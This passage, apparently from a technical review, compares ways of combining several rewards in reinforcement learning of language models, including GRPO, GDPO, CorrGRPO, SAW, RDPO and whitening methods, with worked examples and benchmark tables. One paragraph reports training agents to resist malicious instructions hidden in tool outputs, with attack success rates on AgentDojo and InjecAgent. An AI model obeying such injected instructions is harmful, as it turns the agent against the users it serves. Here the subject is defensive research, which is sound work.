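| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO treats the first three rows alike, although in the second row the better answer earns both rewards and the worse one earns neither. GDPO and GRPO without the division (Dr. GRPO) both give that row twice the advantage. With only two answers, GDPO and Dr. GRPO differ only by a constant factor.

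GRPO and GDPO can give different results in larger groups. Suppose four answers have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), where the first component is correctness and the second is format. The sums are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three answers the same advantage, whether or not it divides by the standard deviation. GDPO (here with the standard deviation that divides by $G$) gives +0.73 to the correct answer, +0.42 to each of the two well-formatted ones and −1.58 to the last. The correct answer gets the highest advantage because fewer answers in the group were correct than were well formatted. If a share $p$ of the group earns a 0/1 reward, standardising sets the gap between earning it and missing it to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gap is 2.0 when half the group earns the reward, and 4.1 when either one answer in sixteen or fifteen in sixteen do.

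Separate standardisation does not recover every lost distinction. If three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the standardised scores are exact opposites and cancel when added. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO yields non-zero advantages in this case where GRPO yields zeros, but that is true only of the scores for each reward before they are added. They also count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more as the number of answers or rewards grows. A higher count isn't valuable in itself, since adding random noise to the rewards would also raise it.

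The full algorithm adds a step to MO-GRPO's formula:

1. Standardise each reward within the prompt's group.
2. Multiply each standardised reward by its weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, and divide by their standard deviation.

The third step stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. It divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of answers or the relative weight of prompts. Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

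### GDPO on tools, mathematics and code

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3, with four answers per prompt. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged five training runs. At 1.5 billion parameters, switching from GRPO to GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. At 3 billion, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters, but 0% correct formatting. A plausible reason is that format rewards differ by at most 1, while correctness rewards can differ by 6, and without the division nothing enlarges the format signal in groups where only format varies.

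In mathematics, one reward was for a correct final answer and the other for using at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
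| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made answers much shorter but somewhat less accurate on these problems, and GDPO lost less accuracy. With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all fifteen comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one. For the two larger models, most of the accuracy differences outside AIME were under a point.

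The coding experiments used DeepSeek-R1-7B and four benchmarks. With rewards for passing tests and for length, the average share of tests passed was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO, and the rates of overlong output were similar. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were almost the same, but GDPO had fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs on every benchmark. On Codecontests, 19.3% of answers were overlong with GRPO, against 15.8% with GDPO, and 3.9% of programs were buggy with GRPO, against 2.5% with GDPO.

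### Making one reward conditional on another

Standardising puts rewards on the same scale but doesn't make them equally easy to learn. In the mathematics runs, both methods reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the length limit. The constraint clearly loosened only at a weight of 0.25.

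Liu and colleagues had more success redefining the easy reward so that it counts only when the hard one is met:

$$\tilde r_k = \begin{cases} r_k & \text{if } r_l \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here the threshold $t$ is 1 and $r_l$ is correctness, so a short answer earns the length reward only if it is right. This removes the pressure to shorten answers on prompts where every answer is wrong. Under the original rewards, only the length reward varies among those answers, so the update favours the shorter ones.

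Conditioning also prevents a short but wrong answer from scoring (0, 1). The remaining vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and any weighted sum with positive weights ranks them in the same order. Choosing between two answers therefore no longer requires trading one reward for the other, although longer reasoning may still make a correct answer more likely.

With the conditional reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training. The share of its answers that ran over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, with 29.2% of its answers over the limit. Redefining the reward improved accuracy on AIME at least as much as switching from GRPO to GDPO did, but it made no real difference to accuracy on MATH, an easier benchmark.

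### Correlations in the denominator

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the weighted sum alone and change what GRPO divides by. They start from an identity for the variance of a sum of $r$ rewards:

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_{l=1}^{r} R_l\Big) = \sum_{l=1}^{r}\sum_{m=1}^{r} \text{Cov}(R_l, R_m)$$

The identity follows from squaring the sum of the rewards' deviations from their means and averaging each product, and it holds exactly in any sample. A reward's covariance with itself is its variance. GRPO divides by the square root of this total, so a reward on a large scale can dominate the denominator.

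In their example, the first two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.98 and the third is only weakly related to either. The covariances add up to 15.55, of which the third reward's variance alone accounts for 14.17, or 91%. The strong relation between the first two barely registers. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding Pearson correlation $\rho_{lm}$:

$$A_i^{\text{Corr}} = \frac{\sum_l \big(R_{l,i} - \text{mean}(R_l)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}$$

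For the example, the correlations add up to about 5.39, so the denominator is 2.32 instead of GRPO's 3.94.

All answers to a prompt share this denominator, so in the example CorrGRPO multiplies every GRPO advantage in the group by about 1.70 and leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. Hu, Jing and colleagues prove that the method changes only how much each prompt counts in the batch. If readability dominates the sum, it dominates CorrGRPO's advantages to the same degree, so CorrGRPO can't fix the problem that MO-GRPO addresses.

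The factor depends on the spread of the total reward as well as on correlation. GRPO's advantages always have a standard deviation of 1 within a group, whereas CorrGRPO's are larger in groups where the total reward is widely spread. Dr. GRPO's advantages also grow with the spread, but the main experiments don't include Dr. GRPO as a baseline.

Hu, Jing and colleagues trained coding models on seven rewards, including syntax, successful execution, passing all tests, similarity to a reference solution, and speed. The table gives average pass@1 over four benchmarks.

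| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO | Gain over GRPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% | 2.09 |
| 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% | 0.80 |
| 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% | 2.27 |
| 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% | 4.21 |

On the 228 test problems from the training dataset, the 7B model solved 24.1% (55 problems) with CorrGRPO and 15.8% (36) with GRPO. But a smaller share of its programs ran without errors with CorrGRPO (80.70%) than with GRPO (85.53%), and CorrGRPO's share was no better than before training. At 0.5B, the number of problems solved on this test differed by two. Adding the new denominator to GDPO lowered the 7B average from 48.88% to 48.21%.

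In tool calling, CorrGRPO raised the share of fully correct calls on held-out examples similar to the training data from 63.4% to 67.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 57.8% to 59.2% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 62.0% to 63.4% for Qwen3-8B. The test had only 71 examples, so these gains amount to three, one and one additional correct calls. On API-Bank, a larger outside benchmark, the gains were 1.1, 3.9 and 2.3 percentage points, in the same order.

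The largest improvements came from agents that must complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. The agents received one reward for completing the task and another for resisting the attack. On AgentDojo, the training environment, a joint score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 84.5% to 86.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for Qwen3-8B. On InjecAgent, which the models had not trained on, the attack success rate fell from 8.8% to 5.5%, from 13.5% to 6.2% and from 13.9% to 8.0% for the same three models, in the same order.

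These security results are hard to attribute to the treatment of correlations. Both rewards were 0 or 1, and each group had four runs. Whenever such a reward varies within a group, its sample standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58, and the factor that separates CorrGRPO from GRPO lies between those values. CorrGRPO's advantages are therefore close to GRPO's multiplied by a constant, which resembles lowering the learning rate or strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A GRPO run with those settings adjusted would be a useful control.

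### Weights that change during training

Standardising each reward can amplify noise when the model has nearly mastered one of them. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers. On the first reward, which the model has nearly mastered, the answers deviate from the mean only by noise: −0.05, +0.05, 0 and 0. On the second, only the first answer succeeds. Standardising turns the noise into −1.41 and +1.41 and gives the real success +1.73. After the rewards are added, the second answer has an advantage of 0.84 and the first only 0.32, so the noise has reversed their order.

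Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) gives less weight to rewards that have stopped varying. At every step, it computes each reward's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) over the whole batch and weights the rewards in proportion to it. For a 0/1 reward with success rate $p$, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 4.4 at 5% success, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%. Rewards on which the model still does badly therefore get more weight.

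He and colleagues tested SAW on tool calling with the same two model sizes as Liu and colleagues.

| Model size | GRPO | GRPO + SAW | GDPO | GDPO + SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| 3B | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

The gains range from about a tenth of a point to one point. SAW adds less than 3% to the time per step, whereas a method that compares the gradients of the separate rewards added 159% to 189%. He and colleagues tested SAW only with two rewards, and they note that adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation and therefore its weight. Because the weights change during training, they also no longer represent a developer's known $w^*$. SAW can multiply its weights by fixed priorities, but the balance between rewards still shifts throughout training.

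### Still one number per answer

The evidence for rescaling is strongest when one reward's spread is much larger than another's, as in the translation experiments. In other cases the evidence is mixed. At the 3B model size, He and colleagues found that GDPO did slightly worse than GRPO on tool calling. In the coding experiments of Hu, Jing and colleagues, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other at every size except 7B.

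These methods change the weights on the rewards, but the model still trains towards a weighted sum of them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, notes that the factor multiplying each token's gradient has the same form in GDPO as in GRPO, but with a different advantage. Within a group, that advantage is a weighted sum of the raw rewards minus a constant. If a group's reward vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49), the balanced answer therefore still can't get the highest advantage. Unlike VPO, these methods also don't reward the model for writing a varied set of answers.

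Redundant rewards also keep their extra influence. Suppose a developer uses three rewards, two of them identical and the third uncorrelated with them. After each is standardised separately, the duplicated reward has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage and the third has 0.45, because the duplicated reward is counted twice. Halving the weight of each copy would restore the balance, but the developer would first have to notice the duplication. Whitening is meant to make that correction automatically.

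## Removing correlation by whitening

Standardising each reward separately doesn't stop a duplicated reward from counting twice, so several recent methods remove the correlations between rewards before adding them. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sum double-counts variation that two rewards share, and cancels useful variation when two rewards are negatively correlated. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of double-counting. CRP and ESR are blood tests that both indicate inflammation, so a doctor shouldn't treat two high results as independent evidence.

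### Whitening two rewards, step by step

Whitening is a linear transformation that turns correlated scores into uncorrelated scores with a variance of 1. The methods below arrange the pairwise correlations in a matrix $\Sigma$ and multiply each answer's standardised scores by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the symmetric matrix that gives the inverse of $\Sigma$ when multiplied by itself. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, this amounts to four steps:

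1. Standardise both rewards, giving $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$.
2. Compute $(\hat r_1 + \hat r_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)/\sqrt 2$. These are uncorrelated, with variances of $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$.
3. Divide each by its standard deviation, so that both have a variance of 1.
4. Undo step 2 by adding and subtracting the results and dividing by $\sqrt 2$ again. This gives the whitened scores $u_1$ and $u_2$.

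Written out, the steps give

$$u_1 = p\,\hat r_1 + q\,\hat r_2, \qquad u_2 = q\,\hat r_1 + p\,\hat r_2$$

$$p = \frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right), \qquad q = \frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.6, $p$ is 1.19 and $q$ is −0.40. The table shows the effect on three answers.

| Standardised scores | Whitened scores |
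|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.79, 0.79) |
| (1, 0) | (1.19, −0.40) |
| (1, −1) | (1.58, −1.58) |

Whitening shrinks the scores when the rewards agree and enlarges them when they disagree. The answer in the middle row is average on the second reward, but its whitened score for that reward is negative because answers that do this well on the first reward usually do better than average on the second.

Many other transformations also produce uncorrelated scores, because rotating whitened scores leaves them uncorrelated. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, prove that the symmetric version, applied to standardised variables, maximises the average correlation between each new variable and its original. In the example, $u_1$ has a correlation of 0.95 with $\hat r_1$. Stopping after step 3 would give one score for the sum and one for the difference, so a developer's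 weight for "length" would no longer correspond to either score. Cholesky whitening instead takes the rewards in order and keeps only the part of each that the earlier ones don't explain. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) uses this method to add a general preference score to a rubric.

With two rewards and equal weights, symmetric whitening does very little. Adding the two formulas gives

$$u_1 + u_2 = \frac{\hat r_1 + \hat r_2}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

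This is the plain sum of the standardised rewards divided by a constant, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change. Whitening can change the ranking only if the weights differ or there are at least three rewards.

### RDPO

Bai and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan developed Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO) to train the company's language model LongCat-Flash on four kinds of task at once. Mathematics and coding prompts each have a correctness reward and a length reward. Instruction-following prompts have a rule-based check and a rubric score, which is a weighted share of the criteria an answer meets. Writing prompts have a length reward, a rubric score and a score from a learned reward model.

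RDPO first replaces the usual standardisation, because a single outlier can dominate the advantages in a small group. For each reward, its quantile-based normalisation works as follows:

1. Sort the answers to a prompt by score and measure the gap between each pair of neighbours.
2. Compress each gap to $\log(1 + \text{gap}/\beta\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the interquartile range of this reward over the whole batch and $\beta$ sets the strength of the compression.
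3. Give the answers positions between 0 and 1, spaced in proportion to the compressed gaps.
4. Convert each position into the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.

After step 3, a gap of $10\beta\sigma$ is only about 3.5 times as wide as a gap of $\beta\sigma$. An outlier therefore keeps its rank but has less influence. Unlike a pure ranking, the method still distinguishes narrow gaps from wide ones.

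RDPO then whitens the normalised scores. It keeps a running average of their covariances and starts whitening after five training steps. Since a mathematics answer has no rubric score, RDPO computes a separate inverse square root of the covariance matrix for each task, using only the rewards that the task provides. It adds the whitened scores with equal weights and standardises the result over the batch, as GDPO does.

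To measure how much information a sum loses through correlation, Bai and colleagues define

$$\eta_{\text{corr}} = \frac{n}{\sum_{j}\sum_{k} |\rho_{jk}|}$$

where $n$ is the number of rewards. For two rewards this is $1/(1+|\rho|)$, which is 1 for uncorrelated rewards, 0.67 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.5 for exact copies. They multiply it by a second term that measures how evenly a method weights the standardised rewards. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 give GRPO a score of 0.69 on that term, while standardising them separately gives 1. RDPO scored higher than GDPO on the combined measure throughout training. This is weak evidence that RDPO trains better models, because whitening pushes the correlation term towards 1 by design.

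A test on a smaller model from the same family separates the effects of the method's two parts. IFEval measures instruction following, and AIME24 measures competition mathematics. The last two columns show results on the hard and creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard.

| Method | IFEval | AIME24 | HumanEval+ (code) | Arena-Hard, hard | Arena-Hard, creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.64 | 59.58 | 82.93 | 12.9 | 30.1 |
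| GDPO | 78.56 | 58.54 | 83.54 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| Quantile step only | 81.70 | 59.69 | 85.37 | 12.3 | 27.5 |
| Whitening only | 81.33 | 60.31 | 84.15 | 13.8 | 25.2 |
| Both (RDPO) | 83.55 | 60.42 | 85.37 | 14.4 | 21.5 |

Whitening alone raised the IFEval score by 2.8 points over GDPO, but reduced double counting probably doesn't explain the gain. Instruction-following prompts have only two rewards, so if these have equal variance after normalisation, whitening can't change how answers to those prompts rank. It can change how much each task counts in the shared batch, because it multiplies a task's advantages by 0.82 if its two rewards have a correlation of 0.5, and by 1.41 if the correlation is −0.5. The gain could come from that shift or from unequal variances. It could also be due to chance, because the table gives one score per method and no error bars. Writing is the only task with three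 rewards, and there the full method did worst on creative prompts.

On LongCat-Flash, RDPO beat GRPO on 12 of 14 benchmarks. The largest gains were on Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 65.8% to 76.1% on hard prompts and from 82.5% to 89.0% on creative ones. The WritingBench score rose from 84.1% to 87.6%. Most differences in mathematics and coding were under three points in either direction. This comparison doesn't include GDPO or a version of RDPO without whitening, so the gains could come from the quantile step or from putting the rewards on comparable scales, rather than from whitening.

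### GEOMA

In *GEOMA*, Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues also transform the reward vectors to remove their correlations, a step they call covariance sphering. They argue that GDPO counts redundant rewards twice and, where rewards conflict, lets the trade-off between them dominate because the scores vary most along it. They also worry that a model can score well on an easy reward at the expense of a hard one, which decorrelation alone would not prevent. *GEOMA* therefore combines the decorrelated scores with a function that favours balance between them, rather than simply adding them.

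One such function is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the scores. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that multiplying one reward by a positive constant doesn't change which option has the highest geometric mean. However, a geometric mean needs positive inputs, and whitened scores average zero, so one must transform them first. The choice of transformation affects the ranking. If one exponentiates the scores, for example, the geometric mean ranks answers exactly as a plain sum of the whitened scores does.

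The other function is a soft minimum. *RVPO* (2026), which applies one to standardised rewards without whitening them, uses the formula

$$-\frac1k \ln\Big(\frac1n \sum_j e^{-k z_j}\Big)$$

where $z_j$ is the score on reward $j$, and a larger $k$ brings the result closer to the lowest score. Two answers with scores of (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the same average, but with $k = 1$ their soft minimums are 1 and 0.57.

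Taking the minimum of whitened scores can lower an answer's score when one of its rewards increases. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, an answer with standardised scores of (0, 0) has a whitened minimum of 0. An answer with (1, 0) is better on the first reward and equal on the second, yet its whitened minimum is −0.40. A soft minimum also ranks the second answer lower at $k = 3$, but not at $k = 1$.

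Gupta and colleagues report that GEOMA beat GDPO on mathematical reasoning and tool calling. In mathematics, it raised accuracy by 1.5% on average and was 1.5 times as token-efficient. These figures measure the combined effect of decorrelation and the balancing function, so they don't show how much whitening contributed.

### How whitening can reverse a reward

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) studies WAS-PO, which whitens the standardised rewards and then adds them with weights the developer chooses. The paper also gives the strongest objection to whitening, that it can train a model to lower a reward the developer wanted to raise.

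Suppose the developer gives two rewards the weights $a$ and $b$, with $a > b > 0$. Substituting the formulas for $u_1$ and $u_2$ into the weighted sum $a u_1 + b u_2$ gives the effective weights on the standardised rewards:

$$v_1 = ap + bq = \frac12\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} + \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

$$v_2 = aq + bp = \frac12\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} - \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

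The weight $v_1$ is always positive. The lighter reward's weight $v_2$ is negative when the second term in its bracket exceeds the first. Since both terms are positive, we can square them and rearrange:

$$(a-b)^2(1+\rho) > (a+b)^2(1-\rho) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

For weights of 1 and 0.5, the boundary is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

| Correlation | Effective weight, first reward | Effective weight, second reward |
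|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | −0.25 |
| 0.99 | 3.03 | −1.97 |

At a correlation of 0.9, an answer with standardised scores of (1, 1) gets a total of 1.09, while an answer with (1, 0) gets 1.33. Training therefore favours the answer that is worse on the second reward. As the correlation approaches 1, the effective weights grow without limit and the total becomes a multiple of $\hat r_1 - \hat r_2$. Standardising the totals over the batch removes this growth, but the weight on the second reward stays negative.

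With two rewards, the correlation above which whitening reverses the lighter one depends only on the ratio of their weights. Weights of 1 and 0.9 require a correlation above 0.99, but with weights of 1 and 0.1, a correlation of 0.2 is enough. Reversal never occurs if the weights are equal or the correlation is negative. For more than two rewards, Olaleye and colleagues prove that if one pair with unequal weights approaches perfect correlation while the other rewards remain distinct, whitening reverses the lighter reward in that pair.

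### Experiments with WAS-PO

Olaleye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software functions, using up to four rewards: accuracy (weight 1.0), format (0.5), length (0.3) and structure (0.2). An answer earned the last three only if its accuracy score was above zero, which made the rewards rise and fall together. The correlation averaged about 0.65 between accuracy and format, and about 0.80 between format and length.

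The table gives the weighted reward averaged over training and the final model's accuracy score on 500 held-out prompts. Training rewards are not comparable between rows because the maximum rises with the number of rewards.

| Rewards | Training: GRPO | Training: GDPO | Training: WAS-PO | Held-out: GRPO | Held-out: GDPO | Held-out: WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
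| 3 | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

WAS-PO had a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs with three rewards and in all three pairs with four rewards. Its held-out accuracy was no better. The difference with three rewards is small enough to be chance, and the drop of 0.03 with four rewards is based on only two runs per method.

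WAS-PO also standardises rewards over the whole batch, whereas GDPO standardises them within each prompt's group, and this could explain GDPO's higher training reward. Unlike WAS-PO, GDPO enlarges even tiny differences in length reward when all four answers to a prompt are well formatted. In a control run with two rewards, batch standardisation without whitening scored 0.965, compared with 0.972 for WAS-PO on the same seeds, so whitening probably didn't cause WAS-PO's lower training reward in that setting. Olaleye and colleagues did not run this control with three or four rewards.

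They also doubt that WAS-PO did better by applying the developer's weights more faithfully. At the average correlations in the three-reward runs, WAS-PO's effective weights were 1.05, 0.30 and −0.15, so it was penalising the length reward.

Reversal was harmful in a separate experiment on grade-school mathematics problems. One reward was for a correct answer, and the other, with a weight of 0.3, was for a correct answer that also used the requested format. With these weights, reversal occurs when the correlation exceeds 0.55, and early in training the correlation was about 0.98. At that correlation, the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01. Given the success rates at step 10, the score gap between a correct answer and a wrong one is about three times as large when the correct answer lacks the requested format as when it has it.

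| Step | WAS-PO: correct | WAS-PO: correct and formatted | GDPO: correct | GDPO: correct and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.5% | 66.6% | 69.1% | 67.5% |
| 50 | 69.7% | 27.7% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 500 | 80.6% | 13.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |

As the model dropped the format, the correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50, which is below the boundary. But WAS-PO uses a running average that takes 69 steps to halve the weight of old data, so it kept penalising the format for longer.

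The tool-calling runs with three and four rewards did not collapse, even though the estimated correlation between the format and length rewards reached 1.000 at times. A likely reason is that the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that earned it, so the model could not lower it much. In the mathematics runs, by contrast, the model could give up the format reward entirely without losing accuracy.

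### How much double counting remains

Symmetric whitening also removes only part of the double counting. Suppose a developer adds two copies of the same standardised reward $\hat r$, each with a weight of 1. The plain sum is $2\hat r$, and the whitened sum is $2\hat r/\sqrt{1+\rho}$, which approaches $2\hat r/\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41\hat r$ as the correlation $\rho$ approaches 1. The pair therefore counts about 1.41 times as much as a single reward, and $n$ copies count $\sqrt n$ times as much.

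In the earlier example of two identical rewards and a third, unrelated one, whitening lowers the duplicated reward's correlation with the advantage from 0.89 to 0.82 and raises the third reward's from 0.45 to 0.58. Counting the duplicated reward only once would make both correlations 0.71.

Multiplying by the full inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ instead of its square root would achieve this. The sum of the two copies becomes $2\hat r/(1+\rho)$, which approaches $\hat r$. For two rewards with weights $a$ and $b$, the effective weights are

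$$v_1 = \frac{a - \rho b}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad v_2 = \frac{b - \rho a}{1-\rho^2}$$

However, under the full inverse, the lighter reward's effective weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds $b/a$. With weights of 1 and 0.5, this threshold is 0.5, compared with 0.8 under symmetric whitening. At a correlation of 0.6, the lighter reward has an effective weight of 0.20 under symmetric whitening and −0.16 under the full inverse.

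The right correction depends on what the developer means by the weights, as Olaleye and colleagues point out. If a weight of 0.3 on length states how much a unit of that reward is worth, the correlation needs no correction, because it describes the model's current answers and doesn't change what a short answer is worth to the developer. Symmetric whitening instead applies the weights to the decorrelated scores. The full inverse makes each reward's covariance with the total equal to its weight, so a reward with a small weight needs a negative effective weight if its correlation with a heavily weighted reward would otherwise raise that covariance above its weight.

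### What supporters of whitening can reply

Supporters of whitening can cite work by Shen, Qiu and colleagues, who had language models choose the better of two answers using lists of yes-or-no criteria. They compared three ways of weighting the same kind of list, testing on a 350-pair subset of JudgeBench and about 10,200 pairs from PPE.

| Judge and benchmark | Equal weights | Weights set by a language model | Whitened weights |
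|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

The gain over equal weights is only about a dozen pairs per judge on JudgeBench, but over 250 on PPE. The justification for the method is an upper bound on the probability of a wrong verdict, which falls as $(w^\top\mu)^2 / (w^\top\Sigma w)$ rises. Here $\mu$ measures how well each criterion predicts the better answer, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the criteria's errors. The best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but finding $\mu$ would require labelled data, so the method assumes that the evidence is spread evenly over the whitened scores, which leads to the inverse square root, $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. If all the original criteria were equally predictive, the best weights under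 the bound would use the full inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}$.

These results show that accounting for correlation can improve a judge that compares existing answers. A model in training, however, can learn to write answers that exploit a negative weight.

A reward with a negative effective weight can still be positively correlated with the advantage. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, the second reward has a correlation of 0.85 with the advantage, because it tends to be high when the first reward is. Training may therefore raise both rewards, but only while they stay correlated. In the mathematics experiment, the format reward started with a correlation of about 0.83 with the advantage, but it collapsed once the model had learned to write correct answers without the format.

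RDPO weights its rewards equally, which rules out reversal for two rewards of equal variance but not for three. Suppose a general quality score has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two other rewards, which are uncorrelated with each other. Whitening then gives the two other rewards effective weights of 2.07 each and the quality score −1.21. The quality score's weight turns negative once its correlation with each of the other rewards exceeds two thirds. RDPO's writing task could resemble this example, since Bai and colleagues expect the reward-model score to correlate with both the rubric score and the length reward.

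### When whitening is safe

Whitening doesn't reverse any reward if every entry of $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$ is zero or positive. With two rewards, this means that the weights $a$ and $b$ are equal or the correlation is at most $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. With more rewards, the developer has to compute the entries from the matrix that the training code inverts. The developer also has to repeat the check during training, because correlations change as the model learns and a running average can lag behind them.

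Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened. Merging is the better remedy for double counting, because the merged reward counts once and can't be reversed. It also makes the remaining correlations easier to work with, since near-duplicates make $\Sigma$ nearly singular, so that small estimation errors cause large changes in the weights. Olaleye and colleagues note that their three- and four-reward experiments contained such near-duplicates. They also advise against whitening a safety reward unless its effective weight is kept non-negative. Developers could set negative weights to zero, or switch whitening off when a reversed reward starts to fall, but neither safeguard has experimental support yet. CorrGRPO, by Hu, Jing and colleagues, avoids reversing rewards by using correlations only in the denominator, which can't change the sign of any reward's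 weight.

When all the effective weights are positive, whitening followed by a weighted sum is equivalent to choosing different weights for the standardised rewards. For example, at a correlation of 0.5, whitening changes weights of 1 and 0.5 to 0.97 and 0.26. A developer could set those weights directly and get the same advantages, as long as the correlation stayed the same.

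## Policies for many weightings

Rescaling and whitening change the effective weights, but the trained model still makes the same trade-off for everyone. A single trade-off is a problem if users want different ones, or if the developer learns the weights only after training. In either case, the reward vector can help because it lets the developer prepare for many weightings at once.

### Two users and three answers

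Suppose a doctor and a patient both ask about a drug's side effects. The model can write three answers, and each gets one reward for detail and one for readability. The doctor's weighting is (0.8, 0.2) and the patient's is (0.2, 0.8). The table gives each user's weighted sum in two cases. In the collinear case, the readability reward is always 0.3 plus half the detail reward.

| Answer | Competing rewards | Doctor | Patient | Collinear rewards | Doctor | Patient |
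|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.84 | 0.36 | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Y | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.70 | (0.7, 0.65) | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Z | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.36 | 0.84 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.24 | 0.36 |

When the rewards compete, the best answer under a fixed weighting is X if detail's weight is above 0.625, Z if it is below 0.375, and Y in between. None of these is best for both users. Y gives each of them 0.70, whereas a model conditioned on the user could give each of them 0.84. When the rewards are collinear, X is best for both users, so a fixed weighting loses nothing.

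If the users' weightings have the average $\bar w$, the most a model can gain from knowing the weighting before it answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max_y w^\top r(y)\big] - \max_y \bar w^\top r(y)$$

If the two users are equally common, this difference is 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14 for the competing rewards and 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 for the collinear ones. A model that never learns which weighting applies can do no better than optimize for the average weighting, so uncertainty about the weights does not by itself justify keeping the vector.

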